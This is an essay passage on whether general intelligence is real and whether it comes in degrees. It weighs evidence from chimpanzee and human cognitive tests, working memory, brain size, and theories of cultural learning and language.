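The other examples do concern breadth. Bats navigate by echoes far better than people can. People find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse has been true for computers, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Human ability therefore seems to be highest where survival depended on it. This is a reason to call human generality limited and uneven, but not to deny that it exists.

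Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over an endless list of tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist should beat it. Their example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The argument assumes that every task needs its own share of the energy. If learning one task helps with the next, a general system needs much less. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, and can do harm when they compete for the same part of a network. How much structure real tasks share is therefore an empirical question, and the airline tables suggest that they share quite a lot.

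They propose replacing AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns. By most people's standards this system would be extremely general, so much of the dispute is about the word "general", which they reserve for an ability to do anything at all.

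### Generality by degrees

If general intelligence does not require ability at everything, one mind can be more general than another. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), takes this view. It accepts that humans cannot learn to play chess as well as the best machines, but points out that Deep Blue could not play draughts, drive to the shop for milk or discover gravity. The methods behind AlphaGo were somewhere in between, because versions of them also played excellent chess and Atari video games but could not have driven to the shop.

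Yudkowsky and Soares recommend judging generality by how much something can learn, because nobody is born knowing how to build a skyscraper. Mice can learn a maze, but humans can learn stranger and more complicated things and are better at combining what they learn.

They illustrate what might make the difference with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can get anywhere and can find a way round the traffic. If the town has 50 places worth visiting, Alice would have to memorise 1,225 routes, one for each pair of places, to match Beth's map. Most people know some routes by heart and have a rough map of the rest, so it is natural to think of generality as a matter of degree.

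Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no mature theory of generality and that they cannot say how to count environments and challenges. There may be no single scale of generality. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defends a "nonlinear model" in which general intelligence is not one unified capacity. Two systems with uneven abilities might both be fairly general without either being more general than the other.

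### The case for a threshold

In 2008 Yudkowsky had suggested that there might also be a critical threshold. This is compatible with degrees, just as water warms gradually and still boils. His debate that year with the economist Robin Hanson, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), includes an imaginary dialogue about why chimpanzees would fail to keep up with early humans. One speaker guesses that learning might build on itself like compound interest as a mind matures, that a brain might become powerful enough to control itself, or that thinking might depend on some "missing gear", without which some kinds of thought are impossible. The threshold is only one of these guesses, and the speaker allows that they could all be true.

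A parable from the same debate illustrates what such a gear might be. Some creatures evolve the ability to add five to things, and later the ability to add six to odd numbers. More special cases follow, until they cover nearly every sum the creatures meet and general addition would no longer give them any advantage. A creature with the general rule could do sums that none of its ancestors had faced. If human thought contains something like the general rule and ape thought contains only the special cases, the two differ in kind.

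In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that human thought has an all-or-nothing property like Turing-completeness. A programming language can express every computation only if it fully meets a certain standard. Ruthenis thinks people can form a concept of any mathematical object, and so of anything that behaves like one. For example, they can think of a mass of traders as a market, even though markets and traders follow different rules. Pen and paper help with things that are too complicated to hold in one's head.

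A critic in the comments objected that the standard is too low to explain much. Some very simple programs are Turing-complete, and computers passed the threshold decades ago without becoming intelligent. Ruthenis replied that a mind must also be able to plan with a new concept as soon as it has formed it. If you had forgotten noughts and crosses and somebody told you the rules, you could work out within an hour that the centre is a good square, without playing a game. By contrast, on this view, an animal eats a new fruit and learns at the same time what it is and whether it is good.

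The physicist David Deutsch holds a similar view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He draws a comparison with ways of writing numbers. Roman numerals need new symbols as the numbers get larger, but a modest change, to ten digits whose values depend on their position, made it possible to write any number.

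Even if people could understand anything, they would still be bad at many things. They understand how bats use echoes, for example, but that does not let them catch moths in the dark. LeCun's examples are about what people can do in practice, so they do not refute Deutsch or Ruthenis.

### What a threshold would predict

If generality is all or nothing, no animal should have only a little of it. Animals could still be clever in many ways, but only at the kinds of problem that evolution or repeated reward had prepared them for. An ape that could plan with a few concepts of a completely new kind, but not with many, would be evidence that generality comes in degrees.

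Ruthenis also argues that if general intelligence did not exist, some animals should have specialised ways of thinking that people cannot follow. We might see octopuses carry out successful plans that made no sense to us. But people can usually work out why an animal does what it does. The critic answered that animal behaviour was baffling at first, and that people came to understand it through long accumulated effort. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, combines the two ideas by arguing that whether one mind can understand another depends first on whether it can think abstractly at all, and then on how much it knows about minds. Another weakness of the octopus argument is that people might not notice things they cannot conceive of.

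Child development is hard to reconcile with the threshold view. A ten-year-old can work out a strategy from the rules of a game, which a newborn cannot do. If the threshold showed up directly in behaviour, there should be an age at which a child suddenly becomes able to learn anything, but parents don't notice one. A defender can say that the mechanism is there from early on, while memory, concentration and the stock of concepts grow slowly. Ruthenis similarly allows that a general intelligence may at first be weak, rarely used and easily overridden by habit. People with modern brains, for example, lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before civilisation. This defence makes the threshold view compatible with gradual improvement, but the view would fit sudden improvement equally well.

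Partly capable AI raises the same problem. Ruthenis describes telling a language model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asking for 3 + vulpnftj. The model answers 2, though it had almost certainly never seen the word used as a variable. Ruthenis attributes this to learned templates, some for variables, some for equations, and more abstract ones for whole kinds of reasoning. If the model has only templates, it should fail whenever a task needs one it lacks. More training would make it broader, but it would keep failing in this way until it developed the missing mechanism. If generality comes in degrees, AI systems should instead handle less and less familiar tasks as they improve.

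Ruthenis warns that it may be impossible to tell a weak general intelligence from a very large set of templates by behaviour alone, but accepts that increasingly abstract templates would lead to full general intelligence in the limit, though perhaps very inefficiently. This is a big concession, because that route to generality has no threshold.

The history of AI gives only indirect evidence about a threshold. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) observes that in field after field, computers took decades to get from the level of a mediocre human to that of a genius. That counts against sudden leaps within a field such as Go. But those programs were specialised, and mediocre humans and geniuses are both on the human side of any threshold between species.

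### Sharp effects from small gains

What a species achieves can change suddenly without a threshold in its ability. One of Yudkowsky's examples from 2008 is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes k further splits on average, the reaction is kⁿ times its original size after n rounds. With k = 0.9994, it shrinks to about 0.25% of its original size in 10,000 rounds. With k about a tenth of one per cent higher, at the 1.0006 that Fermi reached, it grows about 400-fold.

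The same could be true of ideas. If each useful idea leads to 0.9 more on average, a chain of ideas dies out after about ten. At 0.99 the average chain has 100 ideas, and above 1 a chain may never end. A species that learned slightly better than its relatives, or passed slightly more knowledge on to its young, could then look like a different kind of creature.

Long tasks can have a similar effect without any chain reaction. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If the chance of a mistake at each step is e, the chance of success is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰.

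| Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

Goldfeder and colleagues use this kind of calculation to argue against language models, whose mistakes they expect to accumulate over long outputs. But it also implies that a steady fall in the error rate can make long tasks feasible quite suddenly. The calculation assumes that nobody corrects the mistakes, so a system that checks its own work would do better.

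Human achievements are poor evidence that generality is all or nothing, since a small difference of degree could have produced them. Whether generality comes in degrees matters for the claim that developers select for it. If it does, natural selection and gradient descent, which both work by small steps, can favour slightly more general minds. If it is all or nothing, there is no generality to favour until the whole mechanism exists, and its parts must first have been useful for something else. Generality would then begin as a by-product in AI as well as in evolution, whatever the developers were aiming for.

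## How chimpanzees and humans compare on the same tests

The argument starts from the claim that humans are far more general than chimpanzees. Nuclear power plants are imperfect evidence for this, because building one takes many people and a knowledge of physics that chimpanzees are never taught. Psychologists have tried to make the comparison fairer by giving both species the same small problems, usually involving a hidden reward. Chimpanzees do much better on these than the gap in engineering would suggest, and on a few they do better than people.

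### One battery for apes and toddlers

In the best-known comparison, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old and lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo.

The study compared two hypotheses. If humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes, children should outperform them by about the same margin on every task. If humans instead evolved special skills for learning from other people, young children should do better than other apes on social tasks but only equally well on physical ones, at least before school has had any effect.

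Ten of the tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a reward while its container moves, or working out from a rattle which cup holds the food. The other six were social, such as following somebody's gaze or copying a solution. These are the shares of correct responses:

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
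| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results supported the second hypothesis and gave no support to the first. However, a couple of very short tasks account for much of the pattern. Children beat chimpanzees on three of the four causal tasks. The fourth was a single attempt to fetch a reward with a stick, which 74% of chimpanzees managed but only 23% of children. Without that task, the children's average on the causal tasks would be 80% and the chimpanzees' 63%, so the tie would disappear.

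The social result also depends heavily on one task. Learning by watching had three trials but made up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still large but not very different from their lead on the causal tasks without the stick.

Herrmann and colleagues noticed the causal results too, and allowed that humans might specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. On that reading, the human advantage is broader than a social skill but still narrower than being better at everything.

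Researchers have since given the battery to other animals. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and found results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. These abilities may be widespread among clever animals. Alternatively, the battery may be too easy or too coarse to detect whatever distinguishes a chimpanzee from a baboon, in which case it could also miss much of what distinguishes a person from a chimpanzee.

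### Why toddlers and grown apes make a disputed comparison

The children were two and a half, with most of their mental growth ahead of them, while many of the chimpanzees were adolescents or adults. Herrmann and colleagues chose that age because they wanted children who could not yet read or do written arithmetic. The choice makes sense for their question, but we can learn almost nothing about human adults from the equal scores on the physical tasks, because adults would presumably get nearly everything right.

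The human lead seems to grow with age. *Focusing and Shifting Attention* describes a self-control experiment with chimpanzees and with children aged three and six. The three-year-olds and the chimpanzees were about equally good at resisting an immediate reward and at dropping a habit that had stopped working. The six-year-olds controlled their impulses better than either. Wobber et al. (2014) compared the pace of development in young humans, chimpanzees and bonobos, and point out that abilities which appear in the first few months of life are much more alike across the species than those which appear later. The size of the gap therefore depends on the age at which the species are compared, and no age is obviously the right one.

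Critics also argue that the tests are unfair to the apes. Stephen Jay Gould criticised early intelligence testing for comparing groups of people who were very differently prepared for the tests, and Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2019) apply his criticism to ape research in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*. The German children had grown up with people much like the experimenter, and a parent was in the room. The apes had to read the signals of another species, and some had to do so through a mesh panel.

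Herrmann and colleagues anticipated part of this. In a separate test, the apes approached new people and objects more boldly than the children did, and boldness was unrelated to social scores. This addresses the concern about shyness better than the one about upbringing. The researchers also mention that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. They take this as a sign of what living in human cultures can select for, but it also suggests that social tasks partly measure how attuned an animal is to humans.

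### The chimpanzee who remembers numerals

The most famous case of a chimpanzee outperforming people comes from Kyoto. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed five numerals, drawn from 1 to 9, at random positions on a touchscreen. White squares then covered the numerals, and the player had to touch the squares in ascending order of the numbers they hid. With the longest exposure, students and a young chimpanzee called Ayumu both succeeded about 80% of the time, according to Science News' *Chimp Champ*. When the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, too briefly for the eye to scan the screen, the students' success rate fell to 40% while Ayumu's stayed close to 80%.

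But Ayumu had practised the task over many sessions, unlike the students. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people practice, and their accuracy rose to match his.

In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan then turned the task into an online game. Of the roughly 170 people who played, 66 came within 5% of Ayumu's score on five numerals at the shortest exposure. This version was somewhat easier because it always used consecutive numerals starting from 1. With more numerals, people fell behind again. Ayumu reportedly maintains his performance with up to eight numerals, whereas the best player on nine succeeded in only 18% of 174 attempts. In *Primate Memory*, Matsuzawa maintains that no human has matched Ayumu on nine, even after a lot of practice.

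So a chimpanzee may well be better than nearly all people at this one thing, but that doesn't mean chimpanzees have better overall working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Ayumu's mother, Ai, did about as well as students on their first try. Read, Manrique and Walker (2021), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed a wider range of experiments and put the chimpanzee's capacity at about two items, give or take one, against the traditional seven, give or take two, for adult humans. They consider the chimpanzee's capacity comparable to that of a child of four or five.

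Their estimate may be too low. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes a task in which chimpanzees searched boxes for food and had to avoid the ones they had already opened. The best chimpanzees kept track of at least four boxes, and one young chimpanzee kept track of more than seven. These numbers are not directly comparable across experiments, because an "item" might be a box in one and a stone, a nut or a step of a plan in another.

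### Learning things no ape ever needed

Chimpanzees' ability to learn numerals at all may matter more for the question of generality, because wild chimpanzees have no use for them. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023) taught six chimpanzees the order of the numerals from 1 to 19. The chimpanzee Ai learned to describe a display by colour, object and number, labelling five red pencils "red", "pencil" and "5". People usually cite the same kind of evidence for human generality, which is success at a task that evolution never selected for.

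Chimpanzees learn symbols far more slowly than children learn words, though. Matsuzawa reports that the chimpanzee Ai needed 57 daily sessions to learn symbols for eight objects, and that the two other chimpanzees in the project needed 83 and 104. A toddler can often pick up a new word after hearing it a few times. If intelligence is defined as efficiency in learning new skills, that is a very large gap, even if both learners end up knowing the same eight symbols.

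Ai later learned to construct symbols for foods from nine simple shapes. She got the symbol for "carrot" right on the first trial of the first day, and needed an average of 2.8 attempts for each of six foods. Her ability to combine familiar parts in a new way counts against the view that animals lack general intelligence altogether, but not decisively. She had already had years of rewarded training with symbols, and someone who believes there is a threshold for general intelligence could attribute her success to that training.

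### Whether chimpanzees have a general factor

If chimpanzees who do well on one task tend to do well on others, their scores should have a general factor, as human scores do. For *Chimpanzee intelligence is heritable*, Hopkins, Russell and Schaeffer (2014) gave 13 tasks from the Herrmann battery to 99 captive chimpanzees whose family relationships they knew. They looked for dimensions shared by several tasks and for genetic influence on those dimensions.

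Language Log's *When half of a quarter is all, or at least mostly* goes through their figures. The largest dimension captured 23.6% of the variation in scores. Its heritability was 0.538, so inherited differences accounted for a little over half of the variation along it. Multiplying the two gives 12.7% of the total variation in scores. Several newspapers reported this as proof that chimpanzee intelligence is mostly genetic.

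The first dimension accounts for 23.6% of the variance, as it would if every pair of the 13 tasks had a correlation of about 0.17. If the tasks were completely unrelated, each dimension would account for 7.7%, but with only 99 animals, chance alone would raise the largest to roughly 13%. The 23.6% is therefore more than chance would produce, but less than the 40–60% typical of human tests.

Hopkins and colleagues also found genetic correlations between different abilities, which suggests that some genes affect more than one ability. If so, natural selection for one ability could also have improved others.

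An analysis of individual scores from the 2007 study of children and chimpanzees found a factor for spatial ability in both species. The chimpanzees had one further factor, while the children had two, one physical and one social. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, summarise the result as showing a distinct social factor in humans but not in apes. Neither species' scores fitted a single all-purpose ability. The paper also mentions a later battery of tests for memory, inhibition and shifting attention, in which the correlations between tasks were low for both species.

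Low correlations are hard to interpret when the tests are noisy. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.75, the observed correlation is about 0.31. Most ape studies test each animal once and do not report reliabilities, so a real common factor could exist despite low observed correlations.

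Bohn and colleagues dealt with this by testing 43 apes on five tasks every two weeks for a year and a half. Differences between individuals were mostly stable. Four of the tasks measured these differences well, but the test of comparing quantities had a reliability of only about 0.5. With measurement error removed, several of the non-social abilities were clearly correlated, while following a person's gaze was largely unrelated to them. They acknowledge that stable differences in attentiveness or motivation could also produce such correlations. For example, an ape that likes testing sessions might do better on every task.

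*Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026) extends this work to 48 apes and six tasks, and again traces performance mainly to lasting characteristics of the individual. The apes' scores on different social tasks did not correlate, according to Neuroscience News' *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence*, so "social intelligence" may not be a single ability in apes even if it is in children.

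Animals other than chimpanzees may also have a general factor. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the evidence and found it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. But they cautioned that researchers still had to show that the statistical factor reflected an actual general ability, especially in primates.

*General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, notes that general factors reported in animal studies explain 30% to 60% of the variation, depending on the choice of tasks. If every task in a battery rewards an animal for linking a cue with food, a factor may appear because they all test the same kind of learning. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* adds that people may solve test problems by finding rules where other animals rely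 on association. Two species could therefore have equally strong general factors for different reasons.

### What apes have done in recent experiments

Work since 2024 has mostly narrowed the list of things that only humans do. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf, Engelmann and colleagues hid food in one of two boxes and gave chimpanzees a clue to one box, then a clue to the other. The chimpanzees tended to switch boxes when the second clue was stronger and to keep their first choice when it was weaker. They were also more willing to switch when the first clue turned out to be misleading, such as a rattle made by a stone. This requires weighing one piece of evidence against another, rather than just following the latest clue.

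Apes also combine calls. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend analysed 700 recordings of wild bonobos for *Extensive compositionality in the bonobo* (2025) and identified four types of combination whose meaning came from the calls in them. In three of them, one call modified the meaning of the other, roughly as "bad" does in "bad dancer". Other researchers reported the same year that wild chimpanzees change the meaning of calls by pairing them in several ways.

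Bastos and Krupenye (2026) tested pretence in Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with symbols. An experimenter pretended to pour juice into two empty cups, pretended to empty one of them, and asked where the juice was. Kanzi chose the right cup about two-thirds of the time. When offered a choice between real and pretend juice, he usually took the real juice, so he had not simply been fooled. The result shows what an ape brain can support, but it is little evidence of what apes ordinarily do, because Kanzi was one animal with a very unusual upbringing.

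Earlier work had suggested that chimpanzees keep some track of what others believe. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards the place where another individual wrongly expected to find an object, even though the chimpanzees knew it was gone.

### Whether "more general" is the right description

Chimpanzees and humans differ by degrees in memory for places, comparing amounts, self-control and simple inference from clues, and at some ages they hardly differ at all. Three other abilities look almost absent in apes.

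One difference is open-ended language. Ape calls and trained symbols can form short combinations, but nobody has found an ape who tells a story or explains how to do something. Another is active teaching. Matsuzawa watched young chimpanzees in Guinea learn to crack nuts with stones, which they usually manage at four or five years old. Their mothers tolerated them, and even let them steal kernels, but did not instruct them. The third is following long chains of cause and effect. Seed and Tomasello (2010) report that researchers disagree more about whether primates understand how events cause one another over time than about how well they understand objects in space. Read and colleagues argue that apes seem unable to picture a finished hand-axe in a block of stone, which a toolmaker must do before striking off the first flake.

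It is risky to say that apes completely lack any of these abilities, because researchers have found many others in apes that were once thought to be uniquely human. The argument is almost the same whether apes have no capacity for teaching or a very small one.

Deaner et al. (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others*, reasonably suggest that an animal with better general cognition should do better in a variety of unrelated situations. Children of two and a half only partly meet this standard. They did better than the chimpanzees on five of the six social tasks and on several physical ones, but worse at using a stick, adding quantities and following containers that swap places. Adults would surely meet the standard, but it is difficult to measure how far ahead of chimpanzees they are, because most apes would score zero on a test hard enough to challenge adults.

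Step 1 is therefore true of adult humans, but chimpanzees are far less specialised than chess programs. They use the same brain to handle tools, quantities, rivals and even written numerals, though much less well than humans and after far more training. At the age when the two species score closest on the tests, much of the human lead is in learning from other people. A child who can do that will in time acquire nearly every other skill her society has. Evolution could therefore have changed something fairly specific and still produced adults who are more general than chimpanzees.

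## Whether the human advantage lies in the brain or in culture

The second step of the argument is that the biological difference between humans and chimpanzees is small compared with the difference in their achievements. Researchers can measure how the two species' brains differ, but disagree about which differences matter and how much of the human advantage is in the brain at all. Laland and Seed (2021) write in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* that this uniqueness "remains poorly understood". The main proposed explanations are a greater general capacity for handling information, a better ability to learn from other people, and language.

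### A larger primate brain

A human brain weighs about 1.5 kg and a chimpanzee's about 400 g. Humans have about 86 billion neurons and chimpanzees about 28 billion, according to a chapter by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). The chimpanzee figure is predicted from brain size, not counted.

Weight alone is a poor guide, since a cow's brain also weighs about 400 g. In rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, because the neurons get bigger. In primates, it is only 10 or 11 times as large. A rodent with a 1.5 kg brain would therefore have about 12 billion neurons, a seventh of the human number. But humans have about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of that size, divided between the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum in the usual proportions. Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up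 primate brain.

This counts against a radical redesign, but a cell count would not reveal smaller changes in wiring. Researchers also disagree about the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and self-control. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* repeats old figures that put this region at nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. A later study by Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and others, reported in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region, the Hallmark of the Human Brain* (2016), found no such expansion in the region's share of neurons.

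The total number of neurons cannot be the whole explanation either. According to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, elephants have about 251 billion neurons, nearly three times as many as humans. But only 5.6 billion of those are in the cortex, compared with 18 billion in humans, or about a fifth of the human total.

Tripling the neurons may be a small change to the brain's design, since the cells that produce neurons only have to keep dividing for longer before birth. But Herculano-Houzel estimates that every billion neurons uses about 6 kilocalories a day, so a chimpanzee with the extra 58 billion would need about 350 more kilocalories a day. She doubts that great apes could find that much more food on a raw diet, and suggests that our ancestors could support larger brains because they learned to cook.

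### Greater capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that the increase in neurons explains nearly everything else. They use "information capacity" to mean how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. In their view, evolution raised this one quantity, which made language, mathematics and complex tools possible.

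If they are right, other primates should have some success at every task that researchers once considered uniquely human, and much recent work on apes fits this. Apes should also do worse than humans on simple tasks that are not especially human. In one such task, an animal sees three objects and finds food under the odd one out. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to get this right 90% of the time, and monkeys needed 3,508. Children aged three to five needed about 200 on average, and six-year-olds about 100.

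The theory's boldest claim is that a small increase in capacity can produce a new kind of ability. Somebody who can hold only three items in mind will see ABA but never ABAB, so they cannot notice that AB repeats. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this with a program that searches for the shortest rule to generate a sequence. For sequences of fewer than four or five items, there was generally no rule shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner could only memorise them. Similarly, computer science has shown that a machine with memory smaller than log(log n) for an input of length n can recognise only the simplest class of patterns.

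By one estimate, chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory and adult humans about seven, which would put the two species on opposite sides of this line. But the chimpanzees that kept track of four or more food boxes would be on the human side.

Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that information capacity is hard to measure directly. Without a direct measure, it is too easy to infer capacity from the performance it is supposed to explain. The learning speeds also partly reflect upbringing. A five-year-old knows the word "different" and has probably played sorting games, and Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute some of the children's speed to instruction.

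### Knowledge that nobody could invent alone

According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans' main advantage is that they are better at learning from one another, and most of their other advantages come from what they learn. Its best-known defender is the Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), he locates human intelligence in a shared "cultural brain". Nobody could invent vaccines or airliners from scratch, and *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) attributes such achievements to people sharing information within communities and across generations rather than to innate brainpower.

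If this is right, technique should keep improving even when brains stay the same, and it has. Vinding points out that the great leap in science and technology came between early and modern humans, not between apes and early humans. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* reports, for example, that the sequences of signs hunter-gatherers made in Central Europe could carry about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, the forerunner of Mesopotamian writing. These people apparently had the mental capacity for such a system more than 30,000 years before anyone developed one into writing.

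Psychologists have also produced small-scale cumulative culture in the laboratory, by having people make paper aeroplanes or baskets and pass their designs to the next participant. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, a review of this work, reports that designs are more likely to improve along the chain when people can teach or talk, and when groups are larger. The participants don't need to understand why a design works as long as they copy the successful ones, so a society can have techniques that none of its members can explain.

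Chimpanzees have traditions too, but on one view these include only behaviour that each animal could have come up with alone. University of St Andrews' *Do as I do* (2024) calls this the "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis. Van Leeuwen, Detroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested it on two groups totalling 66 chimpanzees. They gave each group a three-step puzzle box, and in three months no chimpanzee opened it. They then trained one animal in each group, and over the next three months 14 others learned to open the box.

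Something similar seems to happen in the wild. Scimex's *Chimpanzees need teachers to learn tool-use* describes a field experiment in which Kathelijne Koops and colleagues gave a community of chimpanzees stones and nuts. The chimpanzees never cracked the nuts, although a nearby community does so regularly.

So chimpanzees can learn from others what they do not discover for themselves. But most of the animals in the puzzle-box experiment did not learn, and van Leeuwen told Utrecht University that humans are much more inclined to copy one another, even when an action has no obvious purpose.

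Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, argue that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) reports, for instance, that humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex over time. Morgan and Feldman think human culture is unusual because it can keep growing in new directions. If so, better copying alone would not explain the difference.

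### Language as a separate adaptation

Language could be a third explanation, or part of the other two. *Why language really is not a communication system* argues that language evolved first as a way of thinking, and that people only later used it to communicate. The paper puts the vocabulary of animals in language experiments at about 300 words. A three-year-old child knows about as many, but a six-year-old knows about 6,000.

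Some linguists trace language to a single mutation that gave humans an operation that joins two elements into a unit and can be applied to its own result. For example, it joins "ate" to "marshmallows", and then joins "Wendy" to the pair. If true, this theory would support step 2 better than any other, because one genetic change would have opened up an unlimited range of thoughts. It implies that apes lack the operation completely and that other human abilities depend on it.

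The evidence is mixed. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a project in which a child and a bonobo had similar experience of language from early infancy. Over nine months of testing around the age of two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 to 3.2 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. But the bonobo understood far more than it could produce. It could distinguish "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water", which requires attention to word order. It had trouble with requests such as "give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", perhaps because of the number of things to remember.

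Symbols can also help apes to think. Most chimpanzees fail at analogies, which require comparing one relation with another, but some that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" succeeded. It is therefore plausible that language amplifies intelligence. It is less convincing as the only cause of the human advantage, because a gene for grammar would not by itself explain why humans are also better at making tools or finding the odd one out.

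### When technique began to accumulate

Stone tools give some idea of when these abilities appeared. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps in making tools of different ages. ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million years* reports the results for 62 ways of making tools at 57 sites. Until 1.8 million years ago, a tool took two to four steps. The maximum rose to seven over the next 1.2 million years, and to 18 from about 600,000 years ago.

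Paige and Perreault take the last rise as a sign of cumulative culture, because a person would be unlikely to invent such long procedures alone. Hearths date from the same broad period, as do blades fixed to handles, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Cumulative culture could have started earlier in materials that rot, such as wood and hide. Many archaeologists also think *Homo erectus*, who made symmetrical hand-axes from about 1.8 million years ago, had some cumulative culture.

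Herculano-Houzel estimates that *Australopithecus* and its relatives had 27 to 35 billion neurons, *Homo erectus* had 62 billion, and *Homo heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals had 76 to 90 billion, which is within the modern range. By these estimates, toolmaking became elaborate at about the time brains reached their modern size.

This timing fits equally well with the capacity account, in which bigger brains made culture possible, and with the idea that culture made bigger brains worth having because there was more to learn. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* models how brains and culture could drive each other's growth. In its simulations, populations that already relied on social learning developed cumulative culture under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85% accurate. Populations that started out learning alone needed nearly 100% accuracy.

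### The arithmetic of copying

A simple calculation shows why accurate copying might matter so much. Suppose somebody invents a skill and passes it to one learner, who passes it to another, and so on until a copy fails. If each copy succeeds with probability p, the expected number of people who ever have the skill, including the inventor, is

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo points out that if the chance of each person passing a skill on to the next rises from 90% to 95%, the expected length of the chain doubles from 10 people to 20. When a skill lasts longer, more people have a chance to improve it or combine it with another.

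Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, studied the effect with a simulation. Each group began with two of ten possible basic skills and went through 5,000 events. In each event, it invented another basic skill, combined two skills, modified one or lost one. Useful skills were less likely to be lost.

When more than half of the events were losses, some groups had periods with no culture. When exactly half were losses, a little culture accumulated, and at 40% far more did. The rate of loss explained 75% of the variation in a combined measure of how rich and complex the culture became. The rate of combining skills explained 30%, and inventing skills from scratch had no significant effect.

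Simple arithmetic helps explain the threshold at one half. Every creative event adds one skill and every loss removes one, so if r is the share of losses, the average change per event is 1 − 2r. That is zero when r is 0.5 and 0.2 when r is 0.4, a gain of about 1,000 skills over 5,000 events. Lewis and Laland also ran simulations in which the four rates varied independently, and losses still mattered most. But the rate of loss is only a stand-in for copying errors, and they say nobody had measured how accurately different species copy.

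Another difficulty is that no species has a single p, because some skills are much harder to copy than others. In an experiment that Cantlon and Piantadosi cite, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied one-stage and two-stage solutions to a puzzle box, but only children copied the three-stage one. The chimpanzees in van Leeuwen's experiment did learn a three-step box, but they had three months. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) likewise found, using a mathematical model, that accurate social learning is more robust when traits are simple and problems are easy.

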